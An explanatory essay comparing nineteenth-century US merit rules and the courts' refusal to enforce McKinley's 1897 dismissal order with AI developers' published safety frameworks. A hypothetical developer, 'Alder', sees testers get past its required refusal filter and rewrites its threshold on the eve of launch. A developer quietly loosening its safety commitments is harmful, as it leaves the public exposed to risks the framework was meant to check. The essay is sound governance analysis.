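# US civil-service merit rules and voluntary AI safety frameworks: how long self-imposed rules last without court enforcement

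## Merit rules, lab safety frameworks and what it means for a rule to last

Under the merit system, people get and keep government jobs based on tested fitness instead of party loyalty. In the US federal government, this system rested for decades on merit rules, which were civil-service rules that presidents issued to their own subordinates under the Constitution and Acts that Congress passed in 1871 and 1883. A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will test its own models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it will then apply. The developer itself interprets the framework and can amend it.

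In 1897 and 1898, federal courts refused to enforce a presidential rule on dismissals, ruling that only the president could punish a breach. The merit rules are a useful comparison because they operated for decades with little help from the courts, while the oldest AI safety framework dates only from 2023. Any lesson is inferred from one historical system and may not apply to AI companies, since the Constitution gives the president a power over executive officers that nobody holds over an AI company.

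### From patronage to examinations

Patronage, also called the spoils system, is the giving of government jobs to political supporters. According to the National Archives' *Pendleton Act (1883)*, George Washington made most of his appointments on merit, but his successors drifted away from the practice. The spoils system was in full force by the time Andrew Jackson won the presidency in 1828. The government grew from about 20,000 employees in Jackson's day to more than 130,000 by 1884, and industrialization made many of their jobs more specialized. Parties expected appointees to spend time and money on campaigns, and job seekers hounded each new president. In 1881 one of them shot President James Garfield, who died of the wound.

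Congress responded in January 1883 with the Pendleton Act, named after Senator George Hunt Pendleton of Ohio, and President Chester Arthur signed it. At first the Act covered only offices in Washington and those customs districts and post offices that had at least fifty employees. Government Executive (2022), drawing on Richard D. White's book *Roosevelt the Reformer*, puts the initial coverage at 14,000 of 133,000 employees. The positions covered by the merit rules at a given date were called the "classified service", and their number changed over the years.

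### How the Pendleton Act divided the work

Congress created a Civil Service Commission of three members, no more than two from the same party. The president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove any of them. Their first duty was to "aid the President, as he may request, in preparing suitable rules".

Congress listed eight provisions for the president's rules to include, among them open competitive examinations, selection from the candidates with the highest grades, a period of probation, and a guarantee that no employee would lose a job for refusing to give money or service to a party. But the rules had to follow this list only "as nearly as the conditions of good administration will warrant". Exceptions were lawful if they were stated alongside the rules and explained in the commission's annual report.

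The commission ran the examinations. It could investigate how officials applied the rules and report what it found, but it could not discipline officials or reinstate dismissed employees.

Coverage depended on the president too. The Act barred anyone from entering a classified position without passing an examination or holding a specific exemption. Congress named the first offices to be classified, but department heads classified further positions "on the direction of the President", and the Act set no timetable. It did not cover laborers or, unless the Senate directed otherwise, people whose appointments needed Senate confirmation.

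Courts could enforce some parts of the Act. Corruptly falsifying an examination mark was a crime punishable by a fine of $100 to $1,000, ten days to a year in prison, or both. An official who dismissed or demoted a colleague over a political contribution faced a fine of up to $5,000, up to three years in prison, or both. These provisions were narrow. The National Archives summary describes the Act as a ban on firing covered employees for political reasons, but the text protects people who refuse to contribute money or political service. It did not cover a clerk whose chief dismissed him simply for belonging to the other party.

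Presidents could fill that gap with rules of their own. Cleveland's *Executive Order* (May 1896), a complete set of civil-service rules, forbade any member of the executive civil service to dismiss another because of political or religious opinions. The penalty for willfully breaking the rules was dismissal by the executive branch itself.

Under the same order, candidates for a merit appointment sat a practical examination, which examiners marked out of 100. Those who averaged 70 or more went onto a register in order of their marks. Veterans with a legal preference needed only 65 and went to the top. When a post fell vacant, the appointing officer asked the commission for names, received the top three on the register and chose one. The choice therefore stayed with the appointing authority, meaning the officer or body with the legal power to fill a post and, unless a law says otherwise, to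 dismiss its holder. The new employee served six months on probation. A few posts needed no examination, such as the private secretaries of department heads and one cashier in each customs district.

Cleveland replaced the previous code with the opening sentence of the 1896 order, which announced that the president "makes and promulgates the following rules and revokes all others". The commission could draft rules but could not make the president adopt them. When it proposed amended rules in 1888, the president answered with a letter of detailed objections, and he issued the rules himself, as Cleveland's *Message Regarding Civil Service Reform* records.

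### Executive orders and the force of law

An executive order is a written directive from the president. Such orders mostly address government officials and agencies, and the public only indirectly (Library of Congress, *Executive Orders*, 2012). Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for Congress, sets out the accepted position that an order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Presidents cited both sources of power for the merit rules. A president can revoke or change any earlier order, including a predecessor's, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on delegated power.

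People use the phrase "force of law" in two senses. The first is about whether the president had the authority to act. A House committee used it in 1957 when it wrote that orders resting on constitutional or statutory authority "may have the force and effect of law", in a passage that the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2010) treats as the most widely accepted description. The second sense is stricter, and it is the one that matters in practice to someone harmed when a rule is broken. In this sense, a rule has the force of law if a court can order compliance with it or give a remedy for its breach.

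An order can meet the House committee's description and fail the stricter test. It can be a valid instruction to every official it addresses and still give a dismissed clerk no grounds to sue. Such a clerk would want an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Courts issue injunctions under equity, the branch of law that provides such orders when money would not repair the harm.

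Rules without the force of law can still affect what people do. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy issued an executive order requiring draft executive orders to go to the budget office, then to the attorney general for legal review, then to the office that publishes the *Federal Register*. As Richards points out, the order attaches no consequence to skipping these steps, and presidents have issued important orders without following them. Still, evidence suggests that the consultation happens regularly.

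### The parts of a safety framework

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, starting with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. They differ a good deal in detail, but most have the same components.

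Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The thresholds most often concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, sets one of its thresholds at the point where a model would enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon.

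An evaluation is a test of whether a model has reached a threshold. Developers usually test before release, and some also test during training and afterward. In seven of the frameworks, developers commit to drawing out the model's full ability, because a less thorough test can miss abilities that a determined user would find.

Safeguards are the protections that a threshold triggers. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, because anyone who copied them could run the model. Others limit what users can get out of the model, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or monitoring accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the link between threshold and safeguard an "if-then commitment": if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use weapons of mass destruction, then the developer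 will add security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

A pause clause is a promise to stop training or releasing a model until the safeguards are ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. G42, for example, promises to restrict a model's deployment if it cannot meet the required deployment safeguards, and to pause further development if it cannot meet the required security.

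All twelve frameworks allow for amendment. Google DeepMind has committed to updating its framework at least once a year, and its *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. Magic, which builds coding models, reserves the right to raise its threshold if public evidence emerges that more capable models are safe. Its board must approve the change, with advice from outside experts.

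Decisions under a framework also tend to stay within the company. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates decide whether a model is fit to deploy. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates that decision to the chief scientist, and at the South Korean company Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Outsiders may test, advise or review. The frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary, since California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

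Suppose a developer called Alder writes in its framework that a model has crossed the biology threshold if students who use it produce workable plans for growing a dangerous virus at least twice as often as students who have only a search engine. Before releasing a new model, Alder tests it on sixty students. Six of the 30 with the search engine produce a workable plan, compared with 15 of the 30 with the model, or 2.5 times as many, so the model has crossed the threshold. The framework now requires a filter that blocks such requests, but Alder's own testers get past the filter in an afternoon. Under the pause clause, the release has to wait, and a rival plans to launch in three weeks. Alder's managers can hold the model back until the filter works, release it anyway and break the framework, or use the amendment procedure to change "twice as often" to "three times as often". If they publish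 the amended version the evening before launch, they can release the model without breaking any rule.

Real thresholds are usually vaguer than Alder's. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an earlier update in the same series, says that developers lack clear methods for defining acceptable risk and that many frameworks do not explicitly tie a capability to the real-world harm it might cause. When a threshold is that vague, a company and its critics can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model has crossed it.

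### Durability and how to judge it

Durability is how well a rule's text, scope and compliance last when following the rule becomes burdensome. The text is the easiest to check, by comparing versions, but the number of amendments is a poor measure of durability because some amendments tighten the rule. Scope is the jobs, people or models the rule covers. Whether people actually comply is often the hardest to observe from outside.

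A rule can last in one of these senses and fail in another. If a president kept the wording of the examination rule but moved two thousand posts onto the list of exceptions, the text would survive but the scope would shrink. A postmaster who always picked the loyal party member from the three names would defeat the rule's purpose without changing its text or scope, and would be difficult to catch. Alder's last-minute amendment changed the text instead, and the company has a perfect record of compliance only because it removed the promise it would otherwise have broken.

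A rule that nobody has wanted to break has not been tested. Presidents had a reason to break merit rules, because following them angered supporters who had expected jobs. An AI developer may have a reason to break its safety framework if following it would delay a release, since the delay could reduce its revenue and its lead over competitors.

Five questions help to place any rule of this kind:

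1. Who wrote the rule? Congress fixed much of the content of the merit rules before the president filled in the rest. A developer that drafts its own framework can decide how demanding every line of it will be.
2. Whom does it bind? The merit rules told officers below the president how to behave. A pause clause has to restrain the same executives who issued it, which is a harder thing to ask of a rule.
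3. Who can punish a breach? It might be a court, a regulator, a superior or a board of directors, and it might be nobody. Having the power to punish is also different from being willing to use it.
4. Who can repeal it, and at what cost? A signature may be all that the law requires, but repeal can still be expensive if voters, employees or customers notice and object.
5. What happened when the rule became costly to keep? Authorship, reach, punishment and repeal can mostly be read off the documents. This answer has to come from what people did.

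## The 1897 rule on dismissals and the courts that would not enforce it

President William McKinley's rule on dismissals became hard to keep almost as soon as he issued it. McKinley, a Republican, succeeded the Democrat Grover Cleveland in March 1897, and his party's new marshals, postmasters and tax collectors found Democrats working under them. Cleveland's 1896 rules had brought many of these subordinates' jobs into the classified service, let their holders stay without taking an examination, and forbidden anyone to dismiss them for their politics.

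### The terms of the order

On July 27, 1897, McKinley added a one-sentence paragraph to the civil-service rules. It allowed an officer to remove someone from a position "subject to competitive examination" only for just cause and on written charges filed with the head of the department or another appointing officer. The accused employee had to have full notice of the charges and an opportunity to answer them. Judges quoted the paragraph in full in several of the lawsuits that followed, including *Carr v. Gordon* (U.S. Circuit Court for the Northern District of Illinois, September 1897).

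Cleveland's ban depended on an officer's motive, which is hard to prove. McKinley's addition was easier to check because it required written charges. But the order did not define just cause or provide for anyone outside the department to hear the defense. An appointing officer could both receive the charges and decide on them. The order also offered no remedy to an employee whose chief ignored it.

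### Carr and Taylor

C. W. Carr ran Station O, a branch of the Chicago post office, at $2,000 a year. On September 3, 1897, the postmaster, Charles Gordon, told Carr by letter that another superintendent would replace him in three days and that he should report to the city division. There he learned that he would have a position in the main post office, but not what it would pay. By his account, no job in that division paid as much as $2,000. He had received no charges and no chance to reply, so he asked a federal court for an injunction. The postmaster did not dispute the facts but argued that Carr's post did not require a competitive examination.

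Judge Jenkins refused the injunction on September 15. The Pendleton Act restricted dismissals only over political money or service. Courts usually assume that when a legislature forbids one thing of a kind, it means to allow the others, so Jenkins concluded that an appointing authority could dismiss people for any other reason, as before. He thought Congress might have had good grounds for this, since a chief needed some control over the people he answered for, and a formal trial of every complaint could bring an office to a halt. The Act would still improve the service, because the chief would have to choose a replacement from people who had passed the examination.

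That left McKinley's order, which Jenkins called "simply an instruction" to the president's appointees about how to treat their own subordinates. Because the president had made the order, he could rescind it whenever he liked, unlike a law. An officer who disobeyed it was answerable only to the president. Jenkins allowed that such orders "may have the force of law" in the sense that courts will uphold what officials do under them. But an official who broke one was not liable in court, and the employee gained no right that a judge could protect.

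Thirteen days after the decision in Carr's case, Judge Baker of the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Indiana decided *Taylor v. Kercheval*. Charles Taylor was an office deputy to the US marshal in Indiana. Carr had not claimed that his transfer was political, but Taylor alleged that the new marshal, Samuel Kercheval, had no complaint about his work and meant to dismiss him solely because he was a Democrat. Kercheval replied with a demurrer, a pleading that asks the court to reject a claim even if every fact in it is true. Baker rejected Taylor's claim even though the demurrer required him to assume that the marshal was about to break the ban on political dismissals.

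Baker reasoned that if the marshal had the power to dismiss his deputies, the court could not interfere with how he used it. If he lacked the power, the dismissal would be "a mere harmless assumption" that any court would treat as void, so Taylor did not need an injunction. The dismissal would still have harmed Taylor, because the marshal had threatened to stop him from working. But Baker said the court could not assume that the attorney general or the president would fail to correct the marshal at once when they heard of it.

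Baker did not need to go further, but both sides had argued the remaining questions, so he addressed them. He wrote that the rules were "not a statute" and did not have the force of law. They governed the internal workings of the executive branch, which had ample power to enforce them itself.

### The West Virginia injunctions

Judge Jackson of the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of West Virginia disagreed. In *Priddie v. Thompson*, decided the day after McKinley issued his order, he stopped a marshal from removing an office deputy. He relied on the 1883 Act and Cleveland's rules and did not mention the new order. He applied the order that November in *Butler v. White*.

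The federal tax service employed William Butler and J. G. Ruckman as storekeepers at the Hannis distillery in Martinsburg, and H. C. Berry as a gauger, who measured the spirits for tax. A. B. White, a Republican, became collector for the district on July 1, 1897, and the three men soon went to court to keep their jobs. Judge Jackson granted Butler an injunction on September 29. The next evening, the commissioner of internal revenue sent telegrams relieving Berry of his post and demoting Ruckman. Jackson concluded that White had arranged this to preempt two more injunctions.

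White denied any political motive. He said the tax service rotated its gaugers to prevent collusion with distillers, and that Berry was careless. The men waiting to take over were former revenue officers who had returned under a rule that let some former employees come back without an examination. One of them, A. L. Hoult, had lost his job in 1893 after the previous change of administration, the same year Berry got his. Jenkins had reasoned that examinations would keep politics out of the choice of replacements, but this exception let a new administration bring back its own people.

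Jackson found that the only ground shown for the removals was "the good of the public service", which he thought too vague to count as a charge. In his view, the president's rules "became a part of the law" because Congress had called for them in the Act. The Act also required all officers concerned to help carry the rules into effect. Jenkins had mentioned this requirement in his summary of the Act but drew no conclusion from it.

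Jackson also had to explain why a court of equity should step in. A salaried office was plainly worth something, he wrote, since people were fighting over it. And no other remedy suited a man who was still in his job. *Quo warranto*, the usual lawsuit over who is entitled to an office, makes the person holding the office prove his right to it. An employee facing dismissal still holds the office, so he has nobody to sue until he has lost it.

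### Why most judges disagreed with Jackson

By the spring of 1898 judges had refused injunctions in at least eight cases. They had a good answer to Jackson's argument that a job was a kind of property. As Baker had pointed out, Congress could never abolish a deputy's office if the deputy owned it.

The U.S. Circuit Court for the District of New Jersey gave the most careful answer on whether the rules were law in *Page v. Moffett* (February 1898), in which several deputy tax collectors sued to keep their jobs. Judge Kirkpatrick looked at the statutes that McKinley and Cleveland had cited as authority. The 1871 Act allowed the president to regulate admission to the civil service and did not mention removal. The 1883 Act dealt with removal only in connection with political money and service. So Congress had not asked for a general rule on dismissals, and the president had made one using his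 own authority over his subordinates. Kirkpatrick accepted that the rule might bind those subordinates like a law, but it gave the deputies no right to their offices, and the president could change or revoke it at any time.

William Morgan, the plaintiff in the Tennessee case *Morgan v. Nunn* (1898), was a general clerk in a tax collector's office. According to his complaint, the new collector, David Nunn, wanted him out because Morgan was a Democrat, but knew that no charge against him would succeed. Nunn instead had him appointed to a less desirable and worse-paid job as a storekeeper and gauger, which Morgan had not applied for. When Morgan sent the papers back unsigned, Nunn announced that he would remove him. Judge Lurton of the U.S. Circuit Court wrote that the president's orders "have been, or are about to be, most flagrantly violated", and that nobody had denied it, but he refused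 the injunction. He agreed that the rules were "dependent for their force upon the vigilance and earnestness of the chief executive".

### Three separate grounds

The judges who refused relied on three propositions, often in the same opinion. They are easy to run together, but they have different consequences.

**Courts of equity do not control removals from office.** The Supreme Court had said so in 1888 in *In re Sawyer*, a case about a city officer. Equity protected property and civil rights, and disputes over public office belonged to the courts of law, which had their own procedures. This objection concerns the remedy, not the rule's validity. It would have defeated Morgan even if Congress had enacted McKinley's order word for word. But an employee could still try a different kind of lawsuit, and Congress could remove the obstacle by expressly giving courts of equity the power to control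 removals.

**The rule is not law.** This point goes further than the limits of equity, because an employee with no legal right under the rule has nothing to enforce in any court. Lurton treated the two points as separate and accepted both. Congress could change this one too, by enacting the rule.

**The power to remove goes with the power to appoint.** The U.S. Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *Matter of Hennen* (1839), also called *Ex parte Hennen*, to officers whose length of service was not fixed by the Constitution or a statute. In 1838 a federal judge in Louisiana dismissed the clerk of his court, Duncan Hennen. He told Hennen that the office had been running "promptly, skilfully and uprightly", and gave the job to a close friend. The Supreme Court would not intervene or look into the reasons for such a removal.

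The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the president in *Parsons v. United States* (May 1897), two months before McKinley's order. Lewis Parsons was a US attorney in Alabama with a four-year commission. Cleveland removed him in 1893, after a little over three years. Parsons replied that the president had no such power, refused to leave, and later sued for his pay. The Court reviewed the history of removals, from a long debate in the first Congress in 1789 to the 1867 law that Congress passed to stop President Andrew Johnson from removing officials without the Senate's consent. Congress had repealed what remained of that law in 1887. The Court concluded that four years was the longest Parsons could serve under one appointment, not a guaranteed term.

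The doctrine is a default that courts apply when Congress has been silent, and Congress can depart from it in at least some cases. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when Congress lets a department head appoint junior officers, it may also limit his power to remove them. The ruling let a naval cadet engineer recover his pay after the navy secretary had discharged him against his will. In *Parsons v. United States*, the Court expressly left undecided whether Congress could also limit the president's removal power.

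### What the Supreme Court decided in White v. Berry

The Supreme Court reversed Jackson in Berry's case, *White v. Berry*, on May 31, 1898. Jackson had reached seven conclusions, including that the Act was constitutional and that the rules were part of the law. Justice Harlan, writing for the Court, needed to address only the seventh, that a court of equity could stop the removals. Following *Sawyer*, he held that it could not.

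Harlan had once doubted that position. When the Court decided *Sawyer*, he shared the view in the chief justice's dissent that the remedies at law might sometimes be too slow to help, but he now treated the matter as settled.

The government had also argued that Berry was still a gauger and had lost only his assignment to the distillery. Harlan did not have to decide whether that was true, because the executive could decide where a gauger worked, and equity could not restore Berry to the office if he had lost it.

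The Court expressly gave no opinion on the other questions, so it did not endorse the view of Jenkins, Baker and Lurton that the 1897 order was not law. It also left open whether an employee might succeed with a remedy at law. Harlan listed several such remedies, including *quo warranto* and *mandamus* (an order that compels an official to carry out a legal duty).

### What courts could still enforce

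The criminal parts of the 1883 Act did not depend on the president's rules. Congress had set the offenses and penalties itself, so no president could rescind them, although the prosecutors who would bring the cases worked for the attorney general. In *Carr v. Gordon*, Jenkins described the ban on political assessments, the practice of collecting party contributions from government employees. Members of Congress, judges and federal officials could not solicit or receive such money from federal employees, and nobody could collect it in a room or building where they worked. Federal employees also could not give one another money for political purposes. Violators faced the same penalties as an official who dismissed a colleague over a political contribution.

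One employee did eventually get a remedy for a breach of McKinley's order. *United States v. Wickersham* (1906) concerned a stenographer in the office of the US surveyor general in Boise, Idaho. The surveyor general suspended him on November 1, 1897, for supposed lack of work. Wickersham sued for his salary in the Court of Claims, which hears money claims against the federal government, and won. The Supreme Court agreed that he was "entitled to the protection" of the 1897 order and that his suspension had no legal effect, because he had been given no written charges and no chance to answer. He received just over six months' pay at $1,100 a year, or roughly $580.

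This counts against the claim that the order was a mere instruction. If a rule has the force of law when a court gives a remedy for its breach, the order had it in Wickersham's case. But the decision was narrow. The Court treated Wickersham as in practice the interior secretary's appointee, so the surveyor general had no power of his own to suspend him. It left open whether the president or another competent authority could have removed him without following the order. Wickersham got money more than eight years late and did not get his job back.

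### Did the executive correct its own officers?

Baker had refused to help Taylor partly because he would not assume that the marshal's superiors would let a wrong stand. But his own opinion gives some reason to doubt that they would have helped. He noted that the attorney general at the time already held that a deputy's job ended with the term of the marshal who hired him. On that view Taylor had no job left to protect, so the attorney general, who was best placed to correct Kercheval, would have had no reason to step in.

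In *Morgan v. Nunn* the attorney general knew of the complaint, since he directed the local federal prosecutor to appear for Nunn. The prosecutor did not deny the breach and argued only that the court had no power to stop it. In West Virginia the commissioner of internal revenue, White's superior, had sent the disputed telegrams himself.

A government can defend its officers against an injunction and still discipline them afterward, and the court opinions might not mention the discipline. Disputes that a superior settled promptly would also have been less likely to reach court, so the lawsuits probably make the executive look worse than it was. They cannot show how far McKinley enforced the order across the service.

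The findings in *United States v. Wickersham* follow one case from the inside, and here the superiors did try:

- **November 1897.** Two weeks after the suspension, the surveyor general reported a backlog and asked for more clerks. The commissioner of the General Land Office, his superior in Washington, told him that he could not claim a lack of work and then hire replacements.
- **February 1898.** The commissioner refused him extra staff except under the civil-service rules, and blamed the backlog on his having dismissed so many people in violation of the law.
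- **April 1898.** The commissioner ordered him to reinstate the clerks whose places had not been permanently filled, and to put any complaints of inefficiency into written charges. The surveyor general reinstated Wickersham and charged him on the same day.
- **May 1898.** The commissioner decided that Wickersham could not work harmoniously in the Boise office. He offered him a job in Washington at $1,000 a year without travel costs, which Wickersham turned down.
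- **June 1898.** The president of the Civil Service Commission complained to the interior secretary that Wickersham and four colleagues were still out of work while other people occupied their positions.
- **August 1898.** The commissioner made the suspension permanent.

Wickersham's superiors saw the breach within three weeks and said so, but he still lost his job. The findings do not mention any penalty for the surveyor general. When Wickersham sued, the government fought his claim up to the Supreme Court.

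Even a president determined to reverse improper dismissals had limited means of doing so. He could order officers to obey the rule and dismiss those he had appointed, but the law gave the hiring and firing of most clerks to department heads. *Matter of Hennen* had said that the president "has certainly no power to remove" such clerks, and by the same reasoning he could not restore them. In *Eberlein v. United States* (1921), the Treasury secretary had removed a customs storekeeper, and the president later issued an order in the storekeeper's favor. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the order only made him eligible for appointment again. He could not return until the secretary reinstated him, and he received no pay for the time between his removal and reinstatement.

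### The doctrine after 1900

*White v. Berry* had directed employees to the courts of law. In May 1902 a newspaper published an article in which a War Department clerk named Taylor, who had no connection to the Indiana case, attacked the president. The secretary of war had an official ask whether she wrote it, draw her attention to the rule on dismissals and give her three days to reply. She admitted writing it but said that nobody had told her of any charge. The secretary dismissed her, and she asked a court of law for a *mandamus* to get her job back.

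She lost in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *United States ex rel. Taylor v. Taft* (1904). The court held that the power to remove was unrestricted except where Congress had limited it, and that it was up to department heads to judge an employee's fitness. It relied on *Keim v. United States* (1900), in which the U.S. Supreme Court had said that courts have no general power to supervise such decisions. It also repeated Jenkins's argument that officials had no reason to dismiss people for politics once examinations controlled who could replace them.

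The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed her appeal for lack of jurisdiction in *United States ex rel. Taylor v. Taft* (1906). The justices held that they could hear the case only if she challenged the validity of the secretary's authority, but she had complained about how he used it. They therefore did not decide whether he had broken the rule or whether a violation would matter.

Thomas O'Neil, a special employee of the Customs Service who lost his job in February 1907, sued for pay, as Wickersham had. In *O'Neil v. United States* (1921), he asked the U.S. Court of Claims for $25,494 in salary up to October 1918. The Treasury secretary had not filed a written statement of the cause, which the rule then required, but the court held that this had no bearing on whether the removal was legal. Unlike the surveyor general in Boise, the secretary had the power to remove because he was the appointing authority.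 The court added that O'Neil's only remedy had been to go "without delay" to a court that could try his right to the office. But when Taylor had gone to court for her job, the judges had told her that they could not review the dismissal.

O'Neil eventually returned to the customs service by executive order, as the U.S. Court of Claims (1928) recounted in a later case. Congress had put the essentials of the rule into a statute in 1912, five years too late to help him. For employees whom the statute did not cover, judges went on citing *Carr v. Gordon* and *Morgan v. Nunn* into the 1950s. The U.S. Court of Claims' *Watson v. United States* (1958) records that the Supreme Court set aside one such ruling in October 1957 and told the lower court to reconsider.

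## How presidents kept, widened and cut back the merit rules, 1871–1912

The 1871 Act that Cleveland and McKinley both cited as authority had already produced one set of merit rules. President Ulysses S. Grant put them into effect in January 1872 and abandoned them in March 1875 for reasons unrelated to the courts.

### Grant's rules

Congress passed the 1871 Act as one section of a spending bill. The Act let the president make rules on admission to the civil service and employ "suitable persons" to examine candidates. Grant appointed a commission led by the writer George William Curtis. The U.S. Senate's *Message of the President of the United States* (December 1871) contains the commission's report and Grant's covering letter.

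The commission estimated that the president appointed about 3,000 officers with the Senate's consent and department heads appointed about 50,000 others. In practice, members of Congress chose many of these appointees. A representative had to find jobs for the people who had worked for his election, and a department head who needed votes for a bill had good reason to hire them. The commission wanted new employees to enter at the lowest grade through competitive examinations and serve six months on probation. Higher posts would go first to people already in the office.

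The commission then asked the attorney general whether Congress could require that a job go to the winner of a competitive examination run by an independent board. He answered that it could not. The Constitution lets Congress give the power to appoint junior officers to the president, the courts or the department heads, and he reasoned that appointing someone means exercising judgment and will. Congress could set conditions for holding an office, but those conditions had to leave the appointing authority some choice. If the authority had to accept the one person a board named, the board would be making the appointment. The authority could, however, follow the board's choice voluntarily.

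To get around this, some reformers suggested that the president order department heads to accept the board's choice, since he could dismiss them. The commission rejected the idea because Congress had given the power of appointment to the department heads. The president could recommend a method to them, but he "cannot properly paralyze that power by intimidation".

The commission decided to send the appointing authority the top three names and let it choose. Cleveland's 1896 rules contain the same procedure. When several posts fell vacant at once, the commission treated the vacancies as if they had occurred one after another. Candidates passed over for the first post stayed in contention for the second, so the appointees to five posts would all come from the top seven. If an officer had instead received three new names for each of the five vacancies, the officer could have appointed the candidates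 ranked first, fourth, seventh, tenth and thirteenth.

An officer could still pick the loyal party man from the three candidates. The commission considered forbidding this but decided against it, partly because nobody could tell whether an officer had obeyed. It also thought the attorney general's reasoning would make such a ban unconstitutional. Cleveland's 1896 rules banned the practice and required officers to ignore any recommendation that revealed a candidate's politics, but it was no easier to find out why an officer had chosen one candidate over another.

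The commission did not propose to restrict dismissals. It thought that officials who dismissed a clerk usually did so to give his job to somebody else. If an examination decided who replaced him, a chief would gain nothing by dismissing a competent clerk, but could still remove a lazy one without having to prove the case as if in court. Judge Jenkins and the D.C. appeals court later gave much the same reason for leaving dismissals to the executive.

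### How the rules collapsed

Grant told the Senate that he had "full power to abridge, alter, or amend" the rules. He promised to carry them out faithfully but warned that they were "not binding, without further legislation, upon my successors". He also needed money, because Congress had provided none to keep the commission going after it drafted the rules. Three of the commission's members could not legally receive extra pay because they already held government posts.

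Grant's order of 1872 applied the rules to jobs including many of the clerkships in Washington and certain positions in 21 customs districts and in the post offices of cities with at least 20,000 people. The order excepted a long list of senior officials, and its last clause allowed exceptions for every position it had not mentioned. Grant also announced in the order that "honesty and efficiency, not political activity, will determine the tenure of office".

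Congress paid for the commission for two years and then stopped. In his annual message of December 1874, which the Miller Center reproduces, Grant wrote that he had followed the rules as closely as the opposition to them allowed and that they had done some good. But he complained that the reform's supporters mostly spoke up to accuse him of breaking it, both when he removed people without charges and when he kept people accused without good grounds. He said that if Congress adjourned without passing a civil-service law, he would take that as disapproval and give up competitive examinations. Congress adjourned in March 1875 without passing one, and he ended the examinations.

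Grant could end the rules as easily as he had begun them, and keeping them meant quarreling with the congressmen whose votes he needed. Those congressmen got their patronage back without having to act. His successor, Rutherford B. Hayes, asked Congress to restore the commission's funding, but Congress did not. The 1871 Act stayed in force, so presidents could still make merit rules during the years when no general rules were in operation.

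### Growth after 1883

When Congress returned to the subject, the Republican majority hoped that the Pendleton Act would help protect Republican officeholders from the next administration. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) explains that the Democrats had won the House in 1882 and Republicans feared losing the presidency in 1884.

The Act also fixed some weaknesses of Grant's system by setting up a permanent commission with salaried members and writing the examination requirement into law. A president who tired of the merit system could still add exceptions or appoint weak commissioners, but he could not end examinations by announcing it in a message to Congress.

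The classified service then grew much faster than the government did:

| Year | Classified positions | Federal civilian jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1883 | about 14,000 | about 133,000 | 11% |
| 1891 | about 34,000 | about 157,000 | 22% |
| 1901 | about 106,000 | about 239,000 | 44% |
| 1910 | about 222,000 | about 389,000 | 57% |
| 1921 | about 448,000 | about 561,000 | 80% |

Some of this growth needed no new decision. The first rules covered post offices with at least fifty employees, which were in 23 cities. Post offices in another 30 cities grew to that size over the next decade, according to Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*. Cleveland's 1896 rules also expanded automatically, covering a customs district as soon as it had five employees and a post office when it began delivering mail to homes. Moreira and Pérez report that only 63 customs employees nationwide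 remained outside the classified service after the 1896 rules.

The larger jumps came from presidential orders. According to the introduction to Cleveland's 1888 message, he raised the number of classified positions from 16,000 to 27,000 by the time he left office in 1889. His 1896 rules went further. Earlier rules had listed the offices in the classified service, but the new ones included everyone working in the Washington departments and in services such as the mints, lighthouses and pension agencies, apart from the groups that the Pendleton Act left out and a few specific exceptions.

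### Why departing presidents extended the rules

Several of the largest extensions came near the end of a president's time in office. Benjamin Harrison lost the November 1892 election, and in January 1893 he put the staff of every post office with free home delivery under the merit rules. Aneja and Xu count 556 cities that joined the merit system as a result. Cleveland issued his 1896 rules ten months before his last term ended. Theodore Roosevelt added thousands of small-town postmasters after the 1908 election, and William Howard Taft added most of the others in October 1912, a few weeks before he lost his bid for re-election.

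A president could protect people his party had appointed without examination by extending the merit rules to their jobs, a practice known as "blanketing in". Under Cleveland's 1896 rules, anyone who held a job on the day it entered the classified service had "all the rights and benefits" of someone who had earned a similar job by examination. A party could fill an office with its supporters and classify it before leaving power, and the rules would then bar the next administration from dismissing them for their politics.

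This gave presidents a reason to extend the merit system even if they cared little for it. Each change of party could also add a group of employees who wanted the rules to continue. But the timing of an extension does not prove why a president made it. Cleveland had supported civil-service reform for years, and a departing president had less to fear from disappointed job seekers. A president could extend the rules both because he believed in reform and because he wanted to protect his friends' jobs.

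Blanketing in also meant that a new administration's supporters could fairly object to merit rules that protected opponents who had won their jobs through patronage. In January 1889, Cleveland ordered the Railway Mail Service into the classified service from mid-March. Harrison took office on March 4 and postponed the change until May, and his officials used the interval to replace many of the clerks.

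### Enforcement without courts

The Civil Service Commission could not punish anyone, but officials needed its list of names to fill most vacancies. The commission also controlled the marking of exams. The 1888 rules in Cleveland's message required it to hide candidates' names from examiners and allowed it to seize any local examining board's records. Under the 1896 rules, examiners were still ordinary government employees but answered only to the commission while doing this work.

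Cleveland's 1896 rules required an officer who appointed someone not entitled to be on the list to revoke the appointment as soon as the commission notified him. Roosevelt's revised rules of 1903 let the commission act without that officer's cooperation. It could report an improper appointment to the officials who paid salaries, and they then had to stop the appointee's pay. This did not help employees who had lost their jobs unfairly, because it only stopped the pay of people who should not have been hired.

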